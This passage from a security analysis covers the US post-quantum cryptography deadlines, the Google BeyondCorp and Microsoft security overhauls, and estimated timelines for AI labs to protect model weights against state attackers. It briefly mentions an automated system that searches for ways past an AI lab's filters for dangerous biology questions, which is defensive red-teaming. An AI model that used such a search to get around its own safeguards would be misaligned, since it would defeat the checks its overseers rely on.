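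The federal transition to post-quantum cryptography began with a presidential memorandum in May 2022 (Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*), and the original target was 2035. A June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), brought that target forward. According to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*, the most important civilian systems must now switch key establishment by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. Key establishment comes first because encrypted traffic recorded today can't be protected later, whereas attackers can't forge signatures until they can break the signature method.

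The paperwork again came quickly. The order gave the budget office 90 days to write instructions for agencies, and Kelley (2026) reported on them in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* three days after the president signed the order. But in October GAO found that agencies were lagging in converting their systems and risked leaving sensitive data open to later decryption, according to Geller (2026) in *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*.

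In its warning of 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. They should list where they use vulnerable encryption, update their connections, and deal with equipment that cannot be patched. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports no change to the 2030 deadline. From 1 January 2027, however, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods. This rule, which predates the warning, keeps agencies from adding to their security debt while they reduce it. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, which is also true of accelerators.

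The warning came after Anthropic disclosed a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main replacement standards. Anthropic said the method posed no practical threat but left the company somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. As recently as March, Stern (2026) had anticipated no major revisions during the transition in slides on the NSA's approved methods. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had broken modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly.

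An agency that converts now might therefore have to convert again. This is some reason to postpone security spending until more is known, but only for the final choice of method. An agency needs a list of where it uses encryption whichever method it ends up using. It can also write its programs so that one setting selects the method, which makes the next replacement much easier. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells encryption management, told Otto that organizations must address their "accumulated cryptographic debt" and be able to replace encryption without disrupting their business.

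Some equipment will still slow agencies down. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon is looking for encryption upgrades that need only new software, with a target date of the end of 2029. The Federal Aviation Administration, which has to convert air traffic control systems to new encryption, expects problems with old infrastructure, compatibility and what its suppliers can provide.

### How far agencies resemble AI labs

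Several causes of federal delay hardly apply to an AI lab. Agencies depend on annual budgets from Congress, and Scott blamed the state of federal networks partly on decades of underfunding and years of uncertain funding. OPM rated the lack of funding for the Shell a high risk. A lab's chief executive can move money and people within days, as Anthropic did when it reassigned about 150 engineers.

Purchasing rules also slow agencies down, but they weren't why the Shell failed. OPM hired a contractor quickly, without competitive bidding, and the project failed because OPM hadn't worked out what the move would involve.

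Labs also have much younger software. The people who wrote it are often still at the company or at least still working, whereas most of the programmers who wrote a 51-year-old tax program have retired or died. But an old payment system changes slowly, so a list of its connections stays accurate for a while, whereas a lab's list may be out of date within a month.

Two less visible causes do carry over to AI labs, because neither comes from Congress or from mainframes. OPM didn't know what it owned, and the people responsible for its systems lost nothing by leaving them insecure. A research manager whose team ships a better model but leaves its storage open to everyone is in much the same position as the owner of an unauthorized system at OPM. Inspectors general published agencies' failures every year, but labs choose what to publish, so outsiders might not notice if a lab had similar failures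 for eight years.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agency takes 66 months to modernize a system: 12 to find out what it connects to, 18 to get the money, 12 to choose a supplier and 24 to do the engineering. A lab that needed almost no time for money and suppliers would take about 36 months. If AI agents also halved the engineering time, the lab would be nearly three times as fast as the agency but would still take two years, half of it spent finding out what the system connects to.

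A lab could shorten that work by keeping an accurate inventory from now on, whichever of the four approaches it prefers. It could also publish one simple figure every quarter, as the federal government does. OPM's experience with smart cards suggests using the share of systems that require a strong login. A lab might soon be able to report that 95% of its employees use strong logins, but outsiders would learn much less from that figure.

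## What the security overhauls at Google and Microsoft show

Google and Microsoft resemble AI labs more than federal agencies do. They can move money and engineers quickly, they write much of their own software, and they had to keep selling products while repairing their security. Both began large overhauls after break-ins by hackers whom investigators connected to China. Google has since linked the two groups of hackers.

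### What Google changed after Operation Aurora

In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers in China had stolen intellectual property from it and got into some Gmail accounts. The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, had targeted more than two dozen companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks, discussed the campaign in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which was mainly about a later theft from Microsoft. According to the review, the hackers wanted to know where a company kept the code for its login system, which engineers worked on it, and how it managed the keys behind its login cookies. An intruder with those keys can forge proof that he has already logged in, so he doesn't need anyone's password.

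Google rebuilt its identity system, the software that checks who is logged in. Wherever possible, Google now records each credential in a database when issuing it, so a forged credential fails because it has no record. Google also automated the replacement of signing keys where it could, which gives a thief less time to use a stolen key.

Google's other big change was to stop trusting its own office network, an early example of zero trust. Until then, a computer on that network could reach internal services directly, and staff elsewhere often used a VPN, an encrypted link into the network. By 2011 Google had decided that this was a problem, partly because more employees were working from homes, hotels and coffee shops (Google, 2019). The new design, BeyondCorp, therefore benefited ordinary employees as well as the security team.

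Ward (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, describes Google's plan to remove the need for a privileged internal network and move the company's applications onto the internet. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, in *BeyondCorp*, explain that access depends on the device, its condition and its user, regardless of which network the request comes from. For example, an engineer might be able to open sensitive code from a hotel on a well-maintained company laptop, but not from her office desk on a laptop that lacks security updates.

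### Moving the staff without stopping their work

*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google built a second network in its final, restricted form and gradually moved employees' computers to it. Computers there reach servers only through gateways that check the user and the device, encrypt the traffic and log it. Google had first considered closing its servers to the old network one at a time, but that would have been hard to coordinate, and each step could have stopped somebody's work. The new network was a clean environment of the kind that supporters of isolation recommend for AI labs, but Google moved the whole company into it rather than a few valuable assets.

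Any program that expected a direct connection to a server would fail on the new network, so engineers had to find these programs first. They sampled the traffic passing through the company's routers, which exposed obvious problems such as shared file servers without strong encryption.

They also put a simulator on employees' computers. While a computer stayed on the old network, the simulator compared its traffic with the new rules and reported anything they would have blocked. Each report showed which employee had the problem and which service needed fixing. Once a computer's traffic complied, software automatically moved the computer to the new network. Employees could also switch the simulator to a mode that blocked the traffic, test their own work, and quickly switch back.

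Most of Google's heavily used applications ran in a web browser, and one type of gateway could protect them all. Within a year, the automatic process had moved more than half of the company's computers.

The preparation took much longer. Google needed years to finish a system that identified each device before letting it onto the network, and several more years before that system could use the company's device inventory to control what each device could access.

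Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp initially caused 0.8% of the issues that technical support handled, and 0.3% by 2017. It caused 30% fewer issues than comparable changes at Google. They roughly estimate that the productivity gains from easier remote work outweighed the project's cost. These figures come from people who worked on BeyondCorp, and support records omit employees who give up on a task without contacting support. Still, the results are encouraging evidence that good tools can make strict access rules tolerable.

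### The exceptions that remained

At first, new computers started on the old network by default, and people who hadn't moved to the restricted network could keep building tools that depended on the old one. Google later reversed the default, one site at a time, and gave exceptions to employees whose work still needed the old network.

*BeyondCorp and the Long Tail of Zero Trust*, a later account from the project's engineers, reports that Google had too many employees to approve each of those exceptions by hand, so full-time staff could grant themselves one by choosing from a list of known incompatible tasks. Google also made exceptions for everyone to use printers, an emergency chat service and SSH, a common way to control another computer remotely.

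After the early success, management support declined. Google underfunded the remaining work and switched off the analysis that had found incompatible programs. More and more people had exceptions, in groups of up to several thousand, and the BeyondCorp team knew less and less about what those people needed.

Google was still clearing exceptions in 2020 and 2021, about ten years after it decided to change. If it had kept moving half of the remaining computers each year, fewer than 2% would have been left after six years. The pandemic helped, because nobody at home could use a network that existed only in the office. Many teams switched to the VPN, which still bases access on the network but has tighter rules with known owners, and Google could then withdraw their access to the old network. It still had to move the remaining VPN users to something better.

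Many of the leftover cases involved large data transfers, work that couldn't tolerate delays, or programs that didn't run in a browser. AI researchers who log in directly to computing clusters and move large files have similar needs. A lab copying BeyondCorp might therefore find much less than half of its work easy to move.

BeyondCorp also does little to stop employees like Linwei Ding from misusing access they need for their jobs.

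### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft began its first famous security overhaul in January 2002, after worms such as Code Red and Nimda had spread through its products. Bill Gates called the program Trustworthy Computing and told all employees to put fixing security ahead of adding features when they had to choose.

Microsoft paused the work of more than 8,500 engineers while it searched the Windows code for flaws and trained its programmers to avoid them. Gates wrote that July that the company had expected this to take 30 days, but it had taken nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million.

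The search missed some serious flaws, including one that the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003. That flaw was also present in Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had released after the search. In 2004 the company made security checks a required part of developing its main products, which probably mattered more in the long run than the two-month stop.

### A signing key from 2016

In May 2023 hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email in the company's cloud. They reached 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in.

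Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. The key belonged to the identity system for consumer accounts, which the company had designed more than 20 years earlier, and engineers replaced that system's keys by hand. Microsoft had automated key replacement in its newer system for business customers but had not yet carried out its plan to do the same for the consumer system. In 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys.

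Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, accepted a consumer key that it should have rejected. Customers had asked for one place to look up both consumer and business keys, and Microsoft provided it without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key and this flaw together gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

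Stopping the key replacements probably looked sensible at the time, because it prevented another outage. Customers notice an outage within minutes, whereas an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. Postponing security work is dangerous when, as at Microsoft, a company can easily see the benefit of waiting but not the risk.

The State Department, not Microsoft, found the intrusion, because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft then investigated 46 possible explanations for how the hackers had got the key. Nine months later it still didn't know, so it couldn't be sure it had fixed the weakness they used.

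The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other large cloud companies already had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had also let an engineer from an acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network, and it took six months to correct an inaccurate public explanation of the key theft.

In January 2024, during the Board's review, Microsoft disclosed another break-in, this time by Russian intelligence. The hackers exploited two pieces of ordinary security debt. According to The Stack's *Microsoft CISO Igor Tsyganskiy*, they entered through an insecure test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud with its own users and settings, and from there reached an insecure application with high-level access to the company's corporate systems.

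### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its second overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. By April 2025 it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 person-years, more than 800 times the most that Anthropic's 150 engineers could have done in three months. Microsoft gave a figure of 35,000 engineers in its November report, also titled *Securing our future* (2025). These are Microsoft's own estimates and may include people whose jobs already involved security.

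Microsoft calls its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) the largest security engineering effort in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the claim because Microsoft halted development of its main products in 2002 but not for SFI. The Cyber Safety Review Board had suggested that Microsoft consider giving new cloud features a lower priority until security had substantially improved.

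The latest figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July. Where the table gives an earlier date, they come from the 2025 reports and Microsoft's summary of progress by objective. The September 2024 figures are from Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push*.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 (September 2024) | 1.4 million (July 2026) |
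| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million (September 2024) | 6.3 million (April 2025), with 560,000 more reported that November |
| Phishing-resistant login | 92% of employee productivity accounts (April 2025) | 99.97% of user and device pairs (July 2026) |
| Business login tokens checked by the standard software | 90% (April 2025) | More than 94% (November 2025) |
| Business signing servers moved to confidential computing | In progress (April 2025) | About 95% (November 2025) |

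Several of these changes address the 2023 theft directly. By September 2024 Microsoft had moved the keys that sign its consumer and business login tokens into specialized hardware and automated key replacement. By April 2025 it had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential computing. Having more services check tokens with the same software makes engineers less likely to repeat the mistake that let attackers use a consumer key to get into business email.

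With login coverage at 92%, a thief who has ten users' passwords has about a 57% chance that at least one of them works without anything else. At 99.97% coverage, that chance falls to about 0.3%. The two coverage figures count slightly different things, but the improvement is large.

Other objectives are moving more slowly. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives, none complete. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three had reached their target, three were nearly there and 12 had made significant progress. If there are still 28, ten haven't made significant progress 32 months into the program. Microsoft's success rate in fixing cloud flaws within its shortened deadlines was 73% in April 2025 and 72% that November, although it had widened the program between those dates.

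In July 2025 the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found another problem with Microsoft's old identity software. One service didn't properly check which customer a certain kind of internal token came from, so an attacker could have taken control of almost any business customer's tenant. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. But the company had been working on identity security for well over a year without finding the flaw itself.

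### How debt returned

The 2002 overhaul concentrated on flaws in the Windows code, while the hackers in 2023 exploited the way Microsoft managed its keys. Some of the new debt came from services that barely existed in 2002. But the consumer identity system was more than 20 years old when the Board reported, so it dated from around the time of Trustworthy Computing, and Microsoft had never finished modernizing it. The Board quoted Gates's 2002 email and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos".

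Google's security debt began to grow again before its overhaul was finished, when managers turned their attention elsewhere. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* warns that keeping old tenants and settings from reappearing is harder than removing them. The total number of unused applications Microsoft has removed nearly doubled after its first big cleanup, so either the first search missed hundreds of thousands of them or employees kept leaving new ones behind.

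The changes most likely to last are those that continue without a manager's attention. Google's new computers start on the restricted network. Microsoft now replaces its signing keys automatically and adds every new tenant to its security emergency system on creation. Its 2002 instruction to put security first depended much more on each new generation of managers agreeing. Microsoft has since tied security to every employee's performance review, which may help, as long as managers don't start treating it as a formality.

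### Whether it takes a breach

All three overhauls followed serious attacks, although the worms of 2001 hit Microsoft's customers more than its own network. This suggests that even very rich companies often put off major security work until an embarrassing failure. Microsoft had earlier warnings. Storm-0558 had broken into its corporate network in 2021, and hackers had targeted other companies' login systems in 2009 and 2011.

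However, companies don't always need to be breached themselves before they overhaul their security. The Board found that other cloud companies had redesigned their identity systems because of Aurora, and Google was the only victim that had publicly confirmed the attack. Anthropic's 2026 effort didn't follow a known theft either. Overhauls without a breach attract less attention, so they may be more common than they appear.

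An AI lab has more reason than Microsoft did to act before a breach. The hackers lost their access almost immediately when Microsoft canceled the stolen key, but a lab has no way to cut off thieves who have copied its weights.

### Two unusual companies

Google and Microsoft employ some of the world's best security engineers and can pay for years of work. In CISO Platform's *Lessons from Our Zero Trust Journey*, a Google employee writes that BeyondCorp took years of hard work by people who were "perhaps the best on the planet" at it. AI labs also have a lot of money and excellent engineers, but their security teams are newer and much smaller.

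Companies also prefer to publish successes. Suppose 100 companies try a similar overhaul and 30 succeed. If half of the successful companies write about it but only one in 20 of the others do, readers will see about 15 successes and three or four failures. They will think four in five overhauls succeed, when fewer than one in three do.

The Google papers are more candid than most and describe years of delay and neglect, although their authors wrote about the worst of it after largely fixing it. Google doesn't say how many intrusions BeyondCorp stopped, and most of Microsoft's figures measure finished work rather than how far a skilled attacker could get.

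The best evidence about either company comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could question Microsoft and the victims. Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to eliminate old technical debt. The government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, before they could examine how well the Secure Future Initiative had worked.

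## How long it would take an AI lab to resist state attackers

Google was still clearing exceptions about ten years after it decided to stop trusting its office network. Published estimates of how long an AI lab would need to reach SL5 are much shorter, mostly between one and five years. But they measure different things, and several build on the same RAND study.

### The published estimates

The table lists the main figures. Two of its sources appear here for the first time. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is background research for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. AI Lab Watch is a blog that examines AI companies' safety policies.

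| Source | Time | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | About a year | Most of a list of urgent measures, if a lab gives them priority |
| RAND, 2024 | "e.g., five years" | Developing and installing defenses against the strongest attackers |
| Dean, April 2025 | About 12 months | Going from SL3 to SL5 with top-priority government help |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Three years, ideally less | Being able to switch SL5 on |
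| Nevo | Two to three years | A national program to make SL5 available |
| AI Lab Watch | A couple of years | The shortest route to SL5 that isn't prohibitively expensive |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | By 2028 or 2029 | Being able to switch SL5 on within six months |

None of these is an estimate for SL3 or SL4 as a whole. RAND's one-year list comes closest for SL3, since it includes several of that level's main requirements, such as an insider threat program and tests by skilled outside attackers. RAND (2024) recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, but doesn't estimate how long they take to add. It said SL5 was not possible at the time and would probably require help from the national security community.

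RAND offered five years only as an example, without a calculation. Ladish repeated the figure in his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, but he took it from RAND and said he didn't know enough to judge it, so his talk adds no independent support.

Dean's estimate is short partly because, in the scenario, China steals a leading model, the US government steps in, and AI systems become better than people at cybersecurity. Dean's test is also easier than RAND's SL5 in one respect, because the lab only has to withstand an attempt to steal the weights in under two months, while SL5 attackers can spend years. In polls at AI security workshops, respondents tended to think SL5 would take more than six months even with top-priority government help.

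AI Lab Watch passed on impressions from conversations with security people. Thiergart's three years and the Task Force's 2028 or 2029 are targets the group set for itself, so they reflect what it hopes to achieve more than what it has found to be likely.

Estimates from 2026 are less specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that by May, early discussions had left the company skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. This is the closest any leading lab has come to publishing its own estimate.

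Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In December 2026, outside reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If both judgments are right, the two companies advanced less than one level in almost three years. Neither was trying to reach SL5 in that time, so they could presumably go faster, but the remaining levels are also harder to reach.

### Being ready for SL5 and running at SL5

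Most of these estimates are about readiness for SL5, which means having the building, chips, vetted staff and tested procedures to start working at that level within a fixed time. A lab is running at SL5 only when its researchers work under those procedures and no copy of the protected weights exists anywhere else.

If a lab has a finished SL5 site but still keeps its best model on the old network, a state can steal the model from there. The finished site only shortens the wait for protection once the lab decides to act. If switching over takes six months and the lab has two months' warning, its weights would be exposed for four months, compared with several years if it had prepared nothing.

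AI Lab Watch, like Nevo, favors aiming for readiness first. But nobody has shown that six months is long enough to switch. In that time a lab would have to move its models, destroy the old copies, and get its researchers comfortable with tools most have never used for real work.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below assumes that a lab starts five strands of work in January 2027 and runs them in parallel. Many of the durations are assumptions because there is little public information about most of them.

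| Strand | Steps, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | Design 9, construction 18, inspection 6 (all assumed) | 33 |
| Chips | Development 33, delivery and installation 6 (assumed) | 39 |
| Network and code | Hardening 3, prototype 6, building and moving 15 (assumed) | 24 |
| Access | Removing standing access 3, limiting the rest 9 (assumed) | 12 |
| People | Setting up a vetting program 6 (assumed), investigations 12 | 18 |

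The chip figure is the midpoint of the range that leading firms gave, 18 months to four years, for hardware that resists tampering by states. The three months for hardening and for removing standing access are roughly how long Anthropic spent on its company-wide effort in 2026. The six months for a prototype come from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), which covers a small trial of isolated working that ran from April through September. Twelve months is the upper end of the average wait for a US government clearance. It stands in for a private equivalent that doesn't exist yet.

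The lab then has to test everything together and repair what fails, which is assumed to take six months. Switching over takes another six, if the Task Force's aim is realistic. So

time until ready = longest strand + 6 months

time until running = longest strand + 12 months

Chips take longest, at 39 months. The lab would be ready in October 2030 and running at SL5 in April 2031.

| Change to the schedule | Last strand to finish | Ready | Running |
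|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chips (39 months) | October 2030 | April 2031 |
| Network and code take half as long | Chips (39) | October 2030 | April 2031 |
| Chip development takes 18 months | Facility (33) | April 2030 | October 2030 |
| The same, and the lab leases a suitable site within 12 months | Chips, network and code (24) | July 2029 | January 2030 |
| Chip development takes four years | Chips (54) | January 2032 | July 2032 |

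Saving a year on network and code doesn't change the finish date. If the lab saves 15 months on chips, it finishes only six months sooner, because it then has to wait for the building. Shortening a strand that isn't the slowest can still be worthwhile, since a lab that blocks outbound traffic in the third month is harder to steal from after that.

The schedule also optimistically treats the strands as independent. In April Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of its isolation trial by 15 May. In early May it moved the date to 30 September so that the same people could harden its existing systems, which turned a six-week phase into a six-month one. If building the new network and moving into it took 30 months instead of the assumed 15, that strand would take as long as the chip strand.

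### What could bring the date forward

AI agents can do much of the work on networks and code. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But agents can't pour concrete or make a chip factory finish sooner. AI Lab Watch therefore suggests that labs concentrate for now on work that AI won't speed up much, and on work that will let AI take over other security projects later.

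AI could help more with the final tests, where each month saved brings the finish date forward. Anthropic has built an automated system that looks for ways past the company's filters for dangerous biology questions. In 24 to 48 hours, it matched or beat the best submission from human testers in all 24 comparisons. The human contests had taken weeks to months. Breaking into a building or a network is a different task, so a lab can't assume the same saving.

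Government help could shorten the two slowest parts of the work, development and construction. In an essay for IFP, a policy think tank, Nevo notes that the US government already has technology for resisting tampering but has declined to share some of it because it is sensitive. Chipmakers might need less development time if they could use this technology. If Nevo's proposed study found a suitable existing site, converting it would save much of the construction time.

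A lab could also protect less by building one of the sites RAND proposed for running finished models. RAND considers the technology proven but recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. If the site took 15 months to build, used accelerators already on sale, and needed only 15 months of network and code work, vetting would take the longest, at 18 months, and the lab would be ready in January 2029. Fifteen months may be too short, because RAND's design includes purpose-built components that engineers would have to verify mathematically. The site also wouldn't protect models still in training.

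Anthropic seems to be moving in this direction. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments, was running workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, and planned to soon move systems that run finished models into isolated environments. It had also begun to introduce the controls it identified in the trial. It hasn't published the productivity results, and it did not work on matching physical security during the trial because it prioritized other work.

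### What could push it back

A fast-growing lab may outgrow its plan. If its computing capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for NVIDIA's chips, it would have about 23 times as much after 45 months. A site designed for today's most sensitive work could then be far too small, and the lab would have to start another or leave some of that work outside. Anthropic added physical security of data centers to its goals in October because it is building more of its own data centers.

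Attackers are improving too. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, though the institute warns that the trend isn't a forecast. Measures that would be enough for SL5 today might not be enough in 2030. Defenders can use the same models, but Nevo expects them to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers, because they have to evaluate and approve each one before installing it in critical systems.

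A lab's readiness also declines as vetted staff leave. If a lab vets 50 people for its protected site and a fifth of them leave each year, only 32 remain after two years. To keep 50, the lab would have to vet ten new people a year, and with a 12-month wait, it would always need about ten in the queue. It would have to keep paying for this even if it were not yet using the site.

### The developers' own dates for automated research

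The Task Force mainly has in mind a lab close to automating AI research. Anthropic thinks it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028.

Every version of the schedule ends after the earlier date, as do the published estimates if a lab starts now. Even Dean's 12-month estimate, which assumes the lab already has a solid SL3, would run until about January 2028. Dean also expected protecting research secrets to take roughly another three to six months. A two-year program that began in January 2027 would end in January 2029, after OpenAI's date, and would produce only readiness.

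An earlier start would have made a large difference. If a lab had begun all five strands in March 2025, when the Task Force was founded, it would have been ready in December 2028 under the basic schedule. That date fits the Task Force's target but doesn't confirm it, because so many of the durations are assumed.

Anthropic's schedule for ordinary hardening is also tight. It considers early 2027 the earliest plausible date for its models to automate research, but it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, several months later. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by the time its models can automate research, but doesn't say that meeting them would stop a state attacker. The models may reach that point after early 2027, which would give the company more time.

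A lab that can't reach SL5 in time still has reason to improve. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that the level of security matters even when a lab can't withstand the most capable attackers. SL4, for example, is meant to stop operations that leading states can run more than 100 times a year.

### Why nobody has tested the estimates

No lab has yet tried to implement all of SL5, so each estimate of how long it would take combines guesses about separate parts. According to AI Lab Watch, companies' published plans stop at about SL3 or SL4 because a company that adopted SL5 alone would fall behind its rivals. It notes one exception, a loosely defined Anthropic aim to resist states.

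A lab that finished would also struggle to prove that it had succeeded. It can check whether the walls are shielded and the staff vetted, but it can't hire a thousand specialists to attack its systems for several years. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords to attack important AI systems. Repeated failures by these agencies would be much better evidence of security than a completed checklist, though a foreign state might still have methods they lack.

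Labs could test the durations much sooner by publishing when they start and finish each strand. The first phase of Anthropic's isolation trial was supposed to include a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. If the company published the timelines, others could replace some of the assumed numbers with estimates from engineers who have tried part of the work.
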